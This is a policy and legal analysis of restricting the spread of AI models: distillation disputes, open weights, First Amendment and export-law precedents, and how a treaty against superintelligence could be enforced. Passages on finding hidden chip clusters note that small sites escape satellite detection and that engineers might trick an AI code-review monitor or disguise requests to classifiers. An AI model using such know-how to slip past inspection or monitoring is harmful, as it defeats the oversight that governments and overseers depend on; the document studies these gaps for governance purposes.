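Someone who can only send questions to a model can still copy part of what it does by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest Llama model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated, and got an assistant that followed instructions quite well for less than $600. The assistant still had much less knowledge than the OpenAI model. Distillation transfers particular skills and habits of reasoning more easily than everything a large model has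 learned.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 16 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $240,000. Distillation on this scale is a very cheap addition to a model's training, though it can't replace the rest of it.

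In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, and threatened investigations and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce gave the Chinese government's first direct answer on July 27. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it argued that distillation was widespread in both countries and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research. When a US cybersecurity advisory repeated the complaint, the ministry called distillation "a neutral technical method" (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*).

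The ministry is right that distillation is common, and developers routinely use it on their own models. But the complaint is about copying a competitor's model without permission. The quality of Kimi K3 doesn't prove the American accusation either. Fable 5 was available for only about 18 days in total before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, which left little time to collect its outputs and train on them. If Moonshot did distil American models, it probably relied mostly on older ones.

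Developers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting the number of requests and hiding the model's reasoning, but hiding o1's reasoning didn't stop DeepSeek from matching that model. Withholding a model from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, removes most of the opportunity for distillation. It also stops ordinary customers from using the model, so a company that depends on sales can't withhold its main product for long.

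### The dispute over open weights

Nobody needs to copy a restricted model if a rival publishes one that is nearly as good. According to National Law Review, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights by July 27. On broader tests, Chinese models are usually some months behind. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That figure overstates their share of the whole market, since many customers buy American models directly from the developers, but plenty of businesses clearly find Chinese models good enough.

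Open-weight models are cheap, and a company can run them on its own computers, where its data stays private and no foreign government can withdraw them. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that American AI companies would themselves suffer if their government could "turn off the switch" overnight. If foreign customers react as he expects, restrictions on American hosted models will push them towards open-weight models.

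The safety argument against open weights is just as straightforward. A bad release is permanent, whereas Anthropic repaired Fable in under three weeks.

In July nearly 200 American startups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, arguing that losing access would make American companies less competitive. China's Ministry of Commerce drew attention to their appeal. The startups had an obvious interest in cheap models, but a general ban would also do little for security. Criminals would ignore it and foreigners could still download the files, so it would mostly restrict American companies that obey the law.

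The United States has so far chosen narrower measures. In 2024 an agency of the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring their risks. The January 2025 rule exempted open weights. Several states and federal agencies have banned DeepSeek from official devices, and the threats of July 2026 targeted companies accused of distillation, not everyone who publishes or uses open weights. Device bans can protect government data from a Chinese service and sanctions may deter copying, but neither stops someone who has already downloaded a dangerous model from using it.

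### How long withholding a model delays others

Withholding a model delays outsiders only until they can get a good enough substitute by whatever route is fastest. So far, these delays have ranged from a week to almost two years.

| Model | What the developer withheld | Time until outsiders had a similar model | How they got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Weights of the full version | 6 months | Graduates trained a copy |
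| GPT-3 (2020) | Weights | 23 months | Meta trained a copy |
| Llama (2023) | Weights, except from approved researchers | 1 week | Leak |
| o1 (2024) | Weights, method and full reasoning | 4 months | DeepSeek released R1 |

Withholding the weights accounts for only part of the 23-month gap. Few groups could afford to train a copy of GPT-3 in 2020, but few could have afforded the chips to run it either, so publishing the weights would have helped fewer people than the gap suggests. The copies also weren't equally good. Nobody has published a study that separates the effect of withholding weights from the cost of training or the slow spread of know-how.

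The lag between the leading closed models and the leading open ones is the best current guide to how long restricting a model delays an attacker who can't train or steal one. Most estimates put this lag at between three and eight months. A few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a withheld model to find and patch flaws before attackers have anything similar. This is the purpose of Project Glasswing. The same delay would probably achieve less in biology, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer to put in place than a software patch.

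This lag depends on whichever capable developer is most willing to publish, so no single developer controls it. If Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their best models while Moonshot publishes its own, outsiders wait only until Moonshot catches up. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI follow Alibaba in withholding their flagship weights, outsiders may have to wait for Mistral or another developer further from the frontier. The details of China's automatic licences could therefore affect the delay more than another American order to a company that already withholds its weights.

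## Legal analysis: which restrictions statutes and courts allow

American law on restricting the spread of AI models and training methods is the most developed, and American courts protect speech more strongly than most. Most cases there depend on two questions: whether a restriction burdens speech that the First Amendment protects, and whether Congress has given an agency the power to impose it. Mark and Scher examine both questions for two policies, keeping AI research secret and requiring licences to release models.

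Under the First Amendment, the government needs stronger reasons the closer a rule comes to censorship.

| Kind of rule | What the government must show | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a publication before it appears | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Order against a paper on efficient training |
| Limit on speech because of its content ("strict scrutiny") | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule | Ban on models that explain how to make a bioweapon |
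| Limit that affects speech but isn't aimed at its content ("intermediate scrutiny") | An important interest and a rule closely related to it | Licence for code because of what it does when run |
| Limit on ordinary goods or business | A legitimate interest and a rational link to it | Limit on chip sales |

### Stopping a paper before publication

A government ban on speech before publication is a classic prior restraint. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional, though in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court accepted that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1971 the Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take their test from that case, requiring the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate,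 and irreparable" damage. But only two of the nine Justices endorsed that wording, so the exact test is less settled than Mark and Scher suggest.

The closest precedent for AI research is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The Progressive, a political magazine, had sent the Department of Energy a draft article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on March 26 Judge Robert Warren ordered it not to publish those parts.

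The magazine argued that Morland's facts were already public. Warren found that some of the central concepts were not, and that picking out and combining the rest had taken skill. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. He weighed the risk of wrongly banning the article, which a later court could correct, against the risk of wrongly allowing it, which could contribute to an irreversible nuclear war.

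Much of this reasoning would also apply to a paper on efficient training, which helps readers avoid approaches that don't work, even if they still need chips and engineers. However, everyone in Warren's court agreed on what a hydrogen bomb does, whereas experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be. Mark and Scher expect a court to want hard evidence of harm. Warren also called the damage "immediate", although a country would have needed years to build the bomb. A higher court might read that word more strictly.

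No higher court reviewed Judge Warren's order, and a ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts. Other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's reference work on the First Amendment. The magazine had been about to print its May issue when Warren ruled, so the ban lasted about six months.

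The government has much more freedom to restrict what people publish if they have agreed to keep secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing before publication. The government could fund AI research on similar terms. Those terms would bind its own laboratories and contractors that accepted them, but not a professor or company that never signed.

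### What the encryption cases decided

Two lawsuits over encryption exports are the main precedents on whether code is speech. In the first, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper with equations, as source code (the version of a program that people write and read) and as instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and exempted the paper only after he sued.

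Bernstein won at first. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. Two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (May 1999). They reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that a computer can't run it until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes.

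The judges also objected to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the judges considered little better than no standard at all. The government had 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review the final decision.

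The Ninth Circuit withdrew this opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, in a one-paragraph order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), though people often still cite the opinion as if it were law. (Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case.) The government then loosened its rules, and the larger panel never heard the case. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reports that Bernstein lost in 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. Bernstein's own website, cr.yp.to, gives the reason as "ripeness", meaning that the dispute was not yet concrete enough to decide. On either account, the court never decided whether the looser rules were constitutional.

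The ruling in the second lawsuit still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. Because code can also control a computer, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms it cites are "real, not merely conjectural". The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

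*Junger* therefore establishes that a government must justify restricting source code, but it does not establish how strong the justification must be in practice. The decision binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, while most leading AI developers are in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

### Whether training code and weights are speech

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. Their argument about algorithms follows *Junger* closely. Engineers write training code in languages such as Python, discuss it and teach it in graduate courses. A court might protect a company's internal code less than an academic's, because the company uses the code mainly to make a product.

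Mark and Scher argue that nobody uses a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to express an idea to another person. They compare weights to object code, since both control what a machine computes, and they read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code. *Bernstein* is weak support for this argument because its holding covered only source code as cryptographers use it and didn't decide whether object code is protected. The opinion also no longer has any legal force.

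There are two other arguments against the distinction. Researchers publish weights partly so that colleagues can study them and check results, which is a normal part of scientific communication. The Sixth Circuit also said that a functional use doesn't by itself remove protection. But no one can read weights the way a musician reads a score, so a court choosing between the analogies would probably find object code closer than sheet music.

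A developer could instead argue that restricting a model burdens the speech of its users. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a model's output as the user's protected speech, much as they protect money spent to spread a political message. The Supreme Court has also protected the right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who wanted to download a Chinese open-weight model could rely on that case.

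Courts have only begun to consider this argument. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Mark and Scher therefore sensibly advise lawmakers to assume that courts will protect models, and to write rules that would survive that protection.

### Licences for releasing models

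A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model is more likely to survive in court than a ban on publishing papers. Courts call a licensing requirement for speech an administrative prior restraint and allow it under four conditions, which come largely from a 1965 case about film censorship. The law must set clear standards, officials must decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A licensing requirement unrelated to the content of speech doesn't need all these safeguards.

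It is hard to say whether safety tests for AI are content-based. A rule that a developer must secure its weights against theft clearly isn't, but a rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a bioweapon clearly is. A court would apply strict scrutiny to the second rule if it regarded the model's answers as speech. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government prohibit a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups how to use international law peacefully, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

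However, the comparison with *Holder* has an important weakness. The Court stressed that the law covered help coordinated with particular groups and did not restrict independent speech. A developer who publishes weights for everyone isn't coordinating with terrorists, even if some of them download the file.

Courts have been more lenient toward rules they thought were aimed at what software does. They have upheld limits on programs that break copy protection and on code for making guns. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. A law against a dangerous model might survive for similar reasons if Congress based it on what the model can do rather than on the opinions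 in its output.

The licence order against Anthropic in June 2026 would have met few of the four conditions. Officials published no standards and had about as much discretion as under the encryption rules that the Ninth Circuit panel rejected. But a court might have decided that using a hosted model isn't speech at all, or deferred to the government on national security. The order ended before a court could settle these questions.

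The government must also follow fair procedures when it takes a licence away. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be at fault. A developer could demand a similar hearing before losing a licence for a model. Courts let the government act first in emergencies, such as when it seizes diseased food, so it could probably suspend a dangerous model before holding a hearing. Mark and Scher recommend licences that expire unless renewed, because an indefinite licence gives its holder a stronger claim to keep it.

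### Published papers and private conversations

American export rules are much stricter about private conversations than about publications. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use certain products. But the regulations exclude information available to the public without restrictions, such as a journal article, a conference talk or a post on an open website.

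They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This exclusion applies only if the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons, so a university laboratory can lose it by letting a company decide which results the laboratory may publish. Teaching in ordinary university courses is also exempt.

Sharing information outside these exclusions can require a licence even if the information never leaves the country. Under the deemed export rule, an engineer in California who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague is treated as exporting it to China. The Ninth Circuit panel noted in *Bernstein* that even a conversation or a look at a document can count as an export. The rule doesn't normally apply to colleagues who are permanent residents of the United States.

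Suppose an American company develops a new way to make a restricted AI chip. The company may need a licence before one of its engineers can describe the method to a Chinese colleague in a private meeting. Unless it has agreed to keep the method secret or the government has classified it, the company needs no licence to publish the method, even though anyone in China could then read it.

The law restricts private transfers of know-how more than publication for two reasons. First, once information is public, requiring a licence to discuss it with foreigners can't keep it from them. Second, requiring a licence to publish would be a prior restraint on speech, whereas a private transfer looks more like a sale.

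Export rules therefore suit knowledge that companies want to keep secret anyway. Most AI training methods aren't on the control list today, but if the government added them, the rules could help stop a company from sharing them with a foreign partner. The rules can't stop a company that decides to publish. For encryption software, the government restricted publication too, by treating a post on the internet as an export unless the author blocked foreign access. In 1997 the U.S. District Court ruled for Bernstein partly because the rules treated encryption software differently from other software. A government that removed the publication exclusion for AI research would probably face the same objection.

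### The Atomic Energy Act as a template

The Atomic Energy Act is the only American law that makes a whole field of private research secret from the start. It defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy.

A law like the Atomic Energy Act for AI would help the government in court. Judge Warren considered the Act a "most vital difference" between The Progressive's article and the Pentagon Papers, because Congress had forbidden people to disclose nuclear weapons data when they had reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help another country. He found this wording clear enough to enforce, and held that "communicates" included publishing in a magazine. But the Act wasn't decisive, because he said he would have banned the article without it.

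Restricted information would be harder to define clearly in AI, because dangerous training methods are hard to separate from ordinary machine learning. A court might strike down a broad definition because it would silence far more speech than necessary. A list of particular methods would be narrower, but it would draw attention to those methods. The most defensible definition would probably cover a narrow class of results, such as methods that an agency had shown to give a model a specific dangerous ability.

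In 1954 Congress had to loosen the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to make it easier to share nuclear data with companies that wanted to build power stations. It also let officials declassify information that posed no "undue risk". An AI law would need a declassification procedure from the start, because thousands of companies already use the methods it might cover.

### Which agency has the power to act

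Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could license models or classify AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency's reading. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a court would almost certainly consider AI licensing a major question.

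President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, which was written to secure supplies for national defence, to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it in 2025. Mark and Scher accept that a President could perhaps treat advanced chips as a scarce material under the Act, but not weights, because anyone can copy them.

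Even with a new law, ordinary rulemaking would be slow, because review and comment alone can take eight months. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. In eight months, the compute needed for a given capability would halve if g is 3 and fall by more than three quarters if g is 10. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps.

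Events since their paper suggest that they underestimated export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department broad power over exports and exempts the department's export rules from the usual comment period and most court review. The June 2026 order against Anthropic needed no new law. Export law can't directly regulate what Americans share with other Americans, but a public release also reaches foreigners. No court has decided whether Congress meant to let the department control AI releases in this way.

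### Why chips raise fewer problems

Selling a chip isn't speech, so a limit on chip sales avoids most of these difficulties. The government doesn't have to prove immediate harm, and Congress has clearly given it power over exports of goods. This is probably the largest legal advantage of compute restrictions over the other two approaches.

The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, so any charge for an export licence, including the 25% fee on H200 sales, is legally risky. The government's claim that renting out computing power counts as an export is also open to challenge, unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

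Limits on computation inside the United States would be much less legally secure than export controls. No existing statute clearly allows a cap on training runs, and the major questions doctrine would require clear authorisation from Congress. The Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for any chips it took. If it only limited how owners used their chips, it might not have to pay, although an owner whose chips became nearly worthless would have a reasonable case for compensation. Inspections of data centres would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

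Developers might also claim that a cap on computation restricts speech indirectly. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. But Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas a cap on large training runs would apply regardless of the model's purpose. A court would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

### Europe and China

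European law gives governments more room to restrict research. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights says scientific research shall be free of constraint, but allows limits that are necessary, proportionate and set out in law. European judges therefore weigh a restriction against its purpose and don't start from a strong presumption against bans on publication.

The Dutch government made Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his paper on H5N1 bird flu to an American journal. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government was entitled to do so, even though EU export rules exempt basic scientific research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so it remains unsettled whether the government can require a licence for such a paper. EU rules have no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so a conversation between colleagues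 in Amsterdam usually needs no licence, whatever their nationality.

The EU's AI Act regulates models more than research. It exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, but presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, an explicit legal power over commercial models that American agencies lack.

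China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and of scientific research, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it. The state secrets law covers science and technology, and officials decide what counts as secret. A researcher would therefore have little chance of overturning a ban in court. The draft export controls of October 2026 still exempt published papers, but this is the government's policy choice rather than a constitutional requirement.

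### How reliable these predictions are

No court has ruled on a law that makes AI research secret. The precedents give only a rough idea of how a court would rule, because there are few of them and the government has influenced which cases became precedents. It dropped the *Progressive* case before an appeals court could rule, loosened the encryption rules before the larger panel could hear *Bernstein*, and lifted the Anthropic order within weeks. If the government avoids rulings it expects to lose, the surviving cases may make its legal position look stronger than it is.

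The evidence before the judge also matters a great deal. Warren relied on sworn statements from the Secretaries of State and Defense and from the physicist Hans Bethe. In a similar case about AI, the same judge might reject a ban a month before a deadly attack and accept it a month after. Mark and Scher's analysis is much more useful for showing what the government would have to prove than for estimating its chance of success.

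A restriction can also have most of its effect before a court strikes it down. Bernstein sued in February 1995 and won repeatedly, but the appeals court put the 1997 order against the Commerce Department's rules on hold during the appeal, and the government kept its main restrictions until January 2000. Five years is far longer than most estimates of how long withholding a model or method delays competitors. A court can suspend a rule at the start of a lawsuit, and judges are more willing to do so when the rule restricts speech. A legally doubtful rule on chips would therefore probably last longer than an equally doubtful ban on publishing papers.

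## Enforcement studies: how breaches would be detected

A restriction that survives in court still does little if nobody detects breaches. Researchers have mostly studied detection for an extreme case, an international halt to the development of more capable AI. But as Barnett points out, a government that only wants to slow or steer AI development needs much the same monitoring, because it also has to know who is training what.

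### Why the draft treaty limits both chips and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition against building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored data centre.

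Scher and his co-authors think limits on chips would not be enough. Algorithmic progress would keep shrinking the clusters that inspectors have to find, and it can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at a threefold yearly rate. Inspectors might get little warning of another such jump. A completely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start. A ban on research would not be enough either, because developers could use existing methods to train ever larger models.

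### How small a data centre inspectors could find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of chip limits into three tasks: controlling chips in known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if the permitted amount of compute falls, because inspectors can have a known data centre switched off and only a few factories make AI chips. But finding hidden chips gets much harder as sites shrink.

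The table combines their description of what sites of each size look like with the draft treaty's estimates of how quickly the chips could reach its 10^24 FLOP limit. Those estimates assume the chips run at half their peak speed for 8-bit numbers.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 day | A building with unusually large cooling equipment, drawing about 10 megawatts |
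| 1,000 | 12 days | A building with the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 4 months | A 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | A few servers in an ordinary room |

A cluster can therefore be large enough to break the limit and still be hard to find. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed every smaller one in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do.

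These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. Under the treaty's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is 300 times the treaty's limit and more than half the estimated compute used to train Grok 4.

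Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to trace this way.

Governments have better tools at home, where they can require owners to register their chips, demand sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. In an appendix to the draft treaty, governments are expected to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the smallest by the second year. The treaty's text allows only 120 days to register them all, which looks unrealistic by comparison. Neither schedule would help detect a project that a government is itself hiding.

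### Watching people instead of chips

Even if inspectors found every cluster larger than 16 H100s, much AI research could continue unnoticed. About half of the innovations in Barnett's list took less hardware than eight H100s, an amount the treaty would let people own without monitoring.

However, a secret team trying to advance the frontier might need larger experiments to tell which methods work at scale. Scher points out that these experiments would make the team easier to detect.

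The best alternative is probably to watch the researchers. Scher and his co-authors counted 2,708 contributors listed for six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. In his later study, Scher says tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter for frontier research. A government could track that many people much more easily than it could find every room containing eight chips.

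Most frontier researchers would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe the authorities would catch them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year (g = 10), it falls a thousandfold in three years. At a tenth of the effort, the same fall would take 30 years if progress slowed in proportion.

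But progress might slow much less than that. Between 1% and 10% of 5,000 people is 50 to 500, and the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists only 199 authors. The remaining researchers would probably achieve little as scattered hobbyists, but they could be a complete frontier team if they all worked for one well-funded state.

### Four ways to check a research ban

Scher's study lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a research ban. Eight would help find covert projects, twelve would monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five would check what monitored chips are doing, and three would stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. He ranked them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Many of the mechanisms have precedents in other fields, which show that governments can set up such schemes but not that they would work for AI.

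**Paid whistleblowers.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for exposing secret AI projects, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Rewards would work best against large projects. If each member independently had a 1% chance per year of reporting the project, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of being exposed within a year, and one with ten people a 10% chance. A state could reduce these chances by choosing loyal staff. Whistleblowing intrudes very little on people who obey the rules, though a government might regard foreign rewards as payments to its citizens for betraying their country.

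**Resident auditors.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The draft treaty would similarly place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers. Auditors might notice a team whose work nobody can explain, or chips running for no obvious reason, but they would probably miss an engineer who tests an idea at home.

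Scher therefore also considers monitoring software on work devices and secure offices where staff can't bring their phones. AI systems could also screen all of a company's code and alert inspectors only to suspicious parts, but engineers might trick the reviewing system or leave some code out. Both forms of monitoring would be a heavy burden on staff. Foreign auditors could learn a company's methods and take them home, spreading the know-how that the treaty is meant to contain.

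**Review of training code.** A secret team with a small cluster would eventually want a bigger one to train a model with its new methods. If inspectors monitored nearly all the large clusters, they could check the code run on them for methods that weren't known before the ban. This is probably the most useful of the four mechanisms against small teams, because inspectors wouldn't have to find the team or its experiments.

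The review would fail against a state that had both secret research and a large secret data centre. Inspectors might also overlook better training data, which is harder to recognise than a new algorithm. The review would expose valuable trade secrets, although the draft treaty would let inspectors read code and data only under supervision and forbid them to take copies.

**Control of models that can do AI research.** Governments could try to prevent developers from building models capable of banned research. Scher gives the example of a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and requires the model to score below some level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could use such a rule to stop an obviously capable model. But a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since further training may bring it out later.

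Such a rule would also come too late for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. The rule would mostly burden ordinary programmers, who would lose improvements to their coding assistants.

### When AI systems do the research

For now, a secret research project needs both skilled people and chips. If AI systems become good enough at research, such a project will need only chips and a suitable model. A state could run many copies of the model without recruiting anyone. Foreign intelligence agencies would see no sudden departures from AI companies, and there would be few people to interview or to become whistleblowers. Scher wrote in June 2026 that people were still important in AI research, but he expected this to change substantially within several years.

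The draft treaty allows people to keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research very much. Once models can do so, limiting training will no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to check what people use finished models for, which would require monitoring chips much more closely. AI companies already use automatic classifiers to detect forbidden requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and could extend them to cover AI research.

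Proving to a rival government that the classifiers cover everything would be much harder. Users can disguise their requests, and the classifiers work only on monitored chips. Since a finished model needs just a few chips to run, inspectors would have to find almost every small cluster. A container with 100 H100s is poorly suited to training a frontier model, but it could run several copies of one continuously to do research. Chip monitoring would therefore become more important as the relevant clusters became harder to find.

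Another option is to build chips that run only approved models. Scher compares this to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music, which have a poor record of preventing copying.

If research were automated, monitoring the AI systems doing it would raise fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring scientists. But many of the requests inspectors screened would still come from ordinary people, who may not want a government to read them.

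### Which failures governments could reverse

Barnett rates the reversibility of 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers losing track of existing chips difficult but not impossible to reverse, because investigators can still find and seize a hidden chip if the state that holds it cooperates or gives in to pressure. If chips spread very widely, he thinks the loss might be effectively permanent.

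He rates failures of chip monitoring as reversible. If governments stop trusting the monitoring equipment, they can switch the chips off and let their rivals' inspectors confirm it. That would be expensive, because nobody could use the chips for harmless purposes either. Hidden chips also fail with age, so if governments tracked new production well, an undeclared stock would gradually shrink.

Barnett rates the failure of a research ban as "difficult" rather than "almost impossible" to reverse. The government can tighten the ban later, but algorithms don't wear out, and it can't make researchers forget the better methods they discovered in the meantime.

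He gives the worst rating to training a catastrophically dangerous model as well as to releasing one. During training, developers run many copies of the weights on different chips and save many intermediate versions. Even a developer that deleted every copy couldn't prove this to a suspicious rival, so governments would have to watch for anyone running the model from then on.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips or how much algorithmic progress would be too much. This is a good argument for cheap preparations, such as building location tracking into new chips, but a weaker one for a halt that might last decades, because Barnett's ratings cover only failures to restrain AI. Unnecessary restraint can also cause irreversible harm, such as deaths that an earlier medical discovery would have prevented.

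### Surveillance, refusal and vague rules

Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. Mass screening would also harm innocent people even if officials meant well. If 20 of 20,000 monitored researchers were breaking the ban, a lie detector that caught 80% of violators and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag 16 violators and about 2,000 innocent people. Scher includes polygraphs on his list, although he accepts that scientists have not found them reliable for screening. He suggests using the results only as a reason to investigate further.

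Scher and his co-authors respond to fears of authoritarianism by arguing that superintelligence would threaten freedom far more, because it could give a handful of people control of the most powerful technology in the world. People who expect superintelligence soon may find this persuasive, but others probably won't, and it doesn't make the surveillance any safer. Some of the proposed safeguards also have drawbacks. For example, a researcher's own government could observe interviews with foreign inspectors to prevent misconduct, but few scientists would expose a secret state project in front of one of that state's officials.

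States may also refuse inspections. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The world probably has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about as much as 100 H100s, so inspectors could only follow up specific suspicions. A day's notice is also enough to move a few servers, although inspectors could search vehicles leaving the site.

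A bigger weakness is that the whole Executive Council would have to consent to every such inspection. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse surprise inspections, but no member has ever requested one.

Barnett is more hopeful, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deeply distrusting each other. The first of these treaties led to hundreds of inspections within a few years. But a missile silo is much easier to identify than a server room inside a military base. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power lines and supply records could partly replace access to such bases, but these methods work poorly for small clusters.

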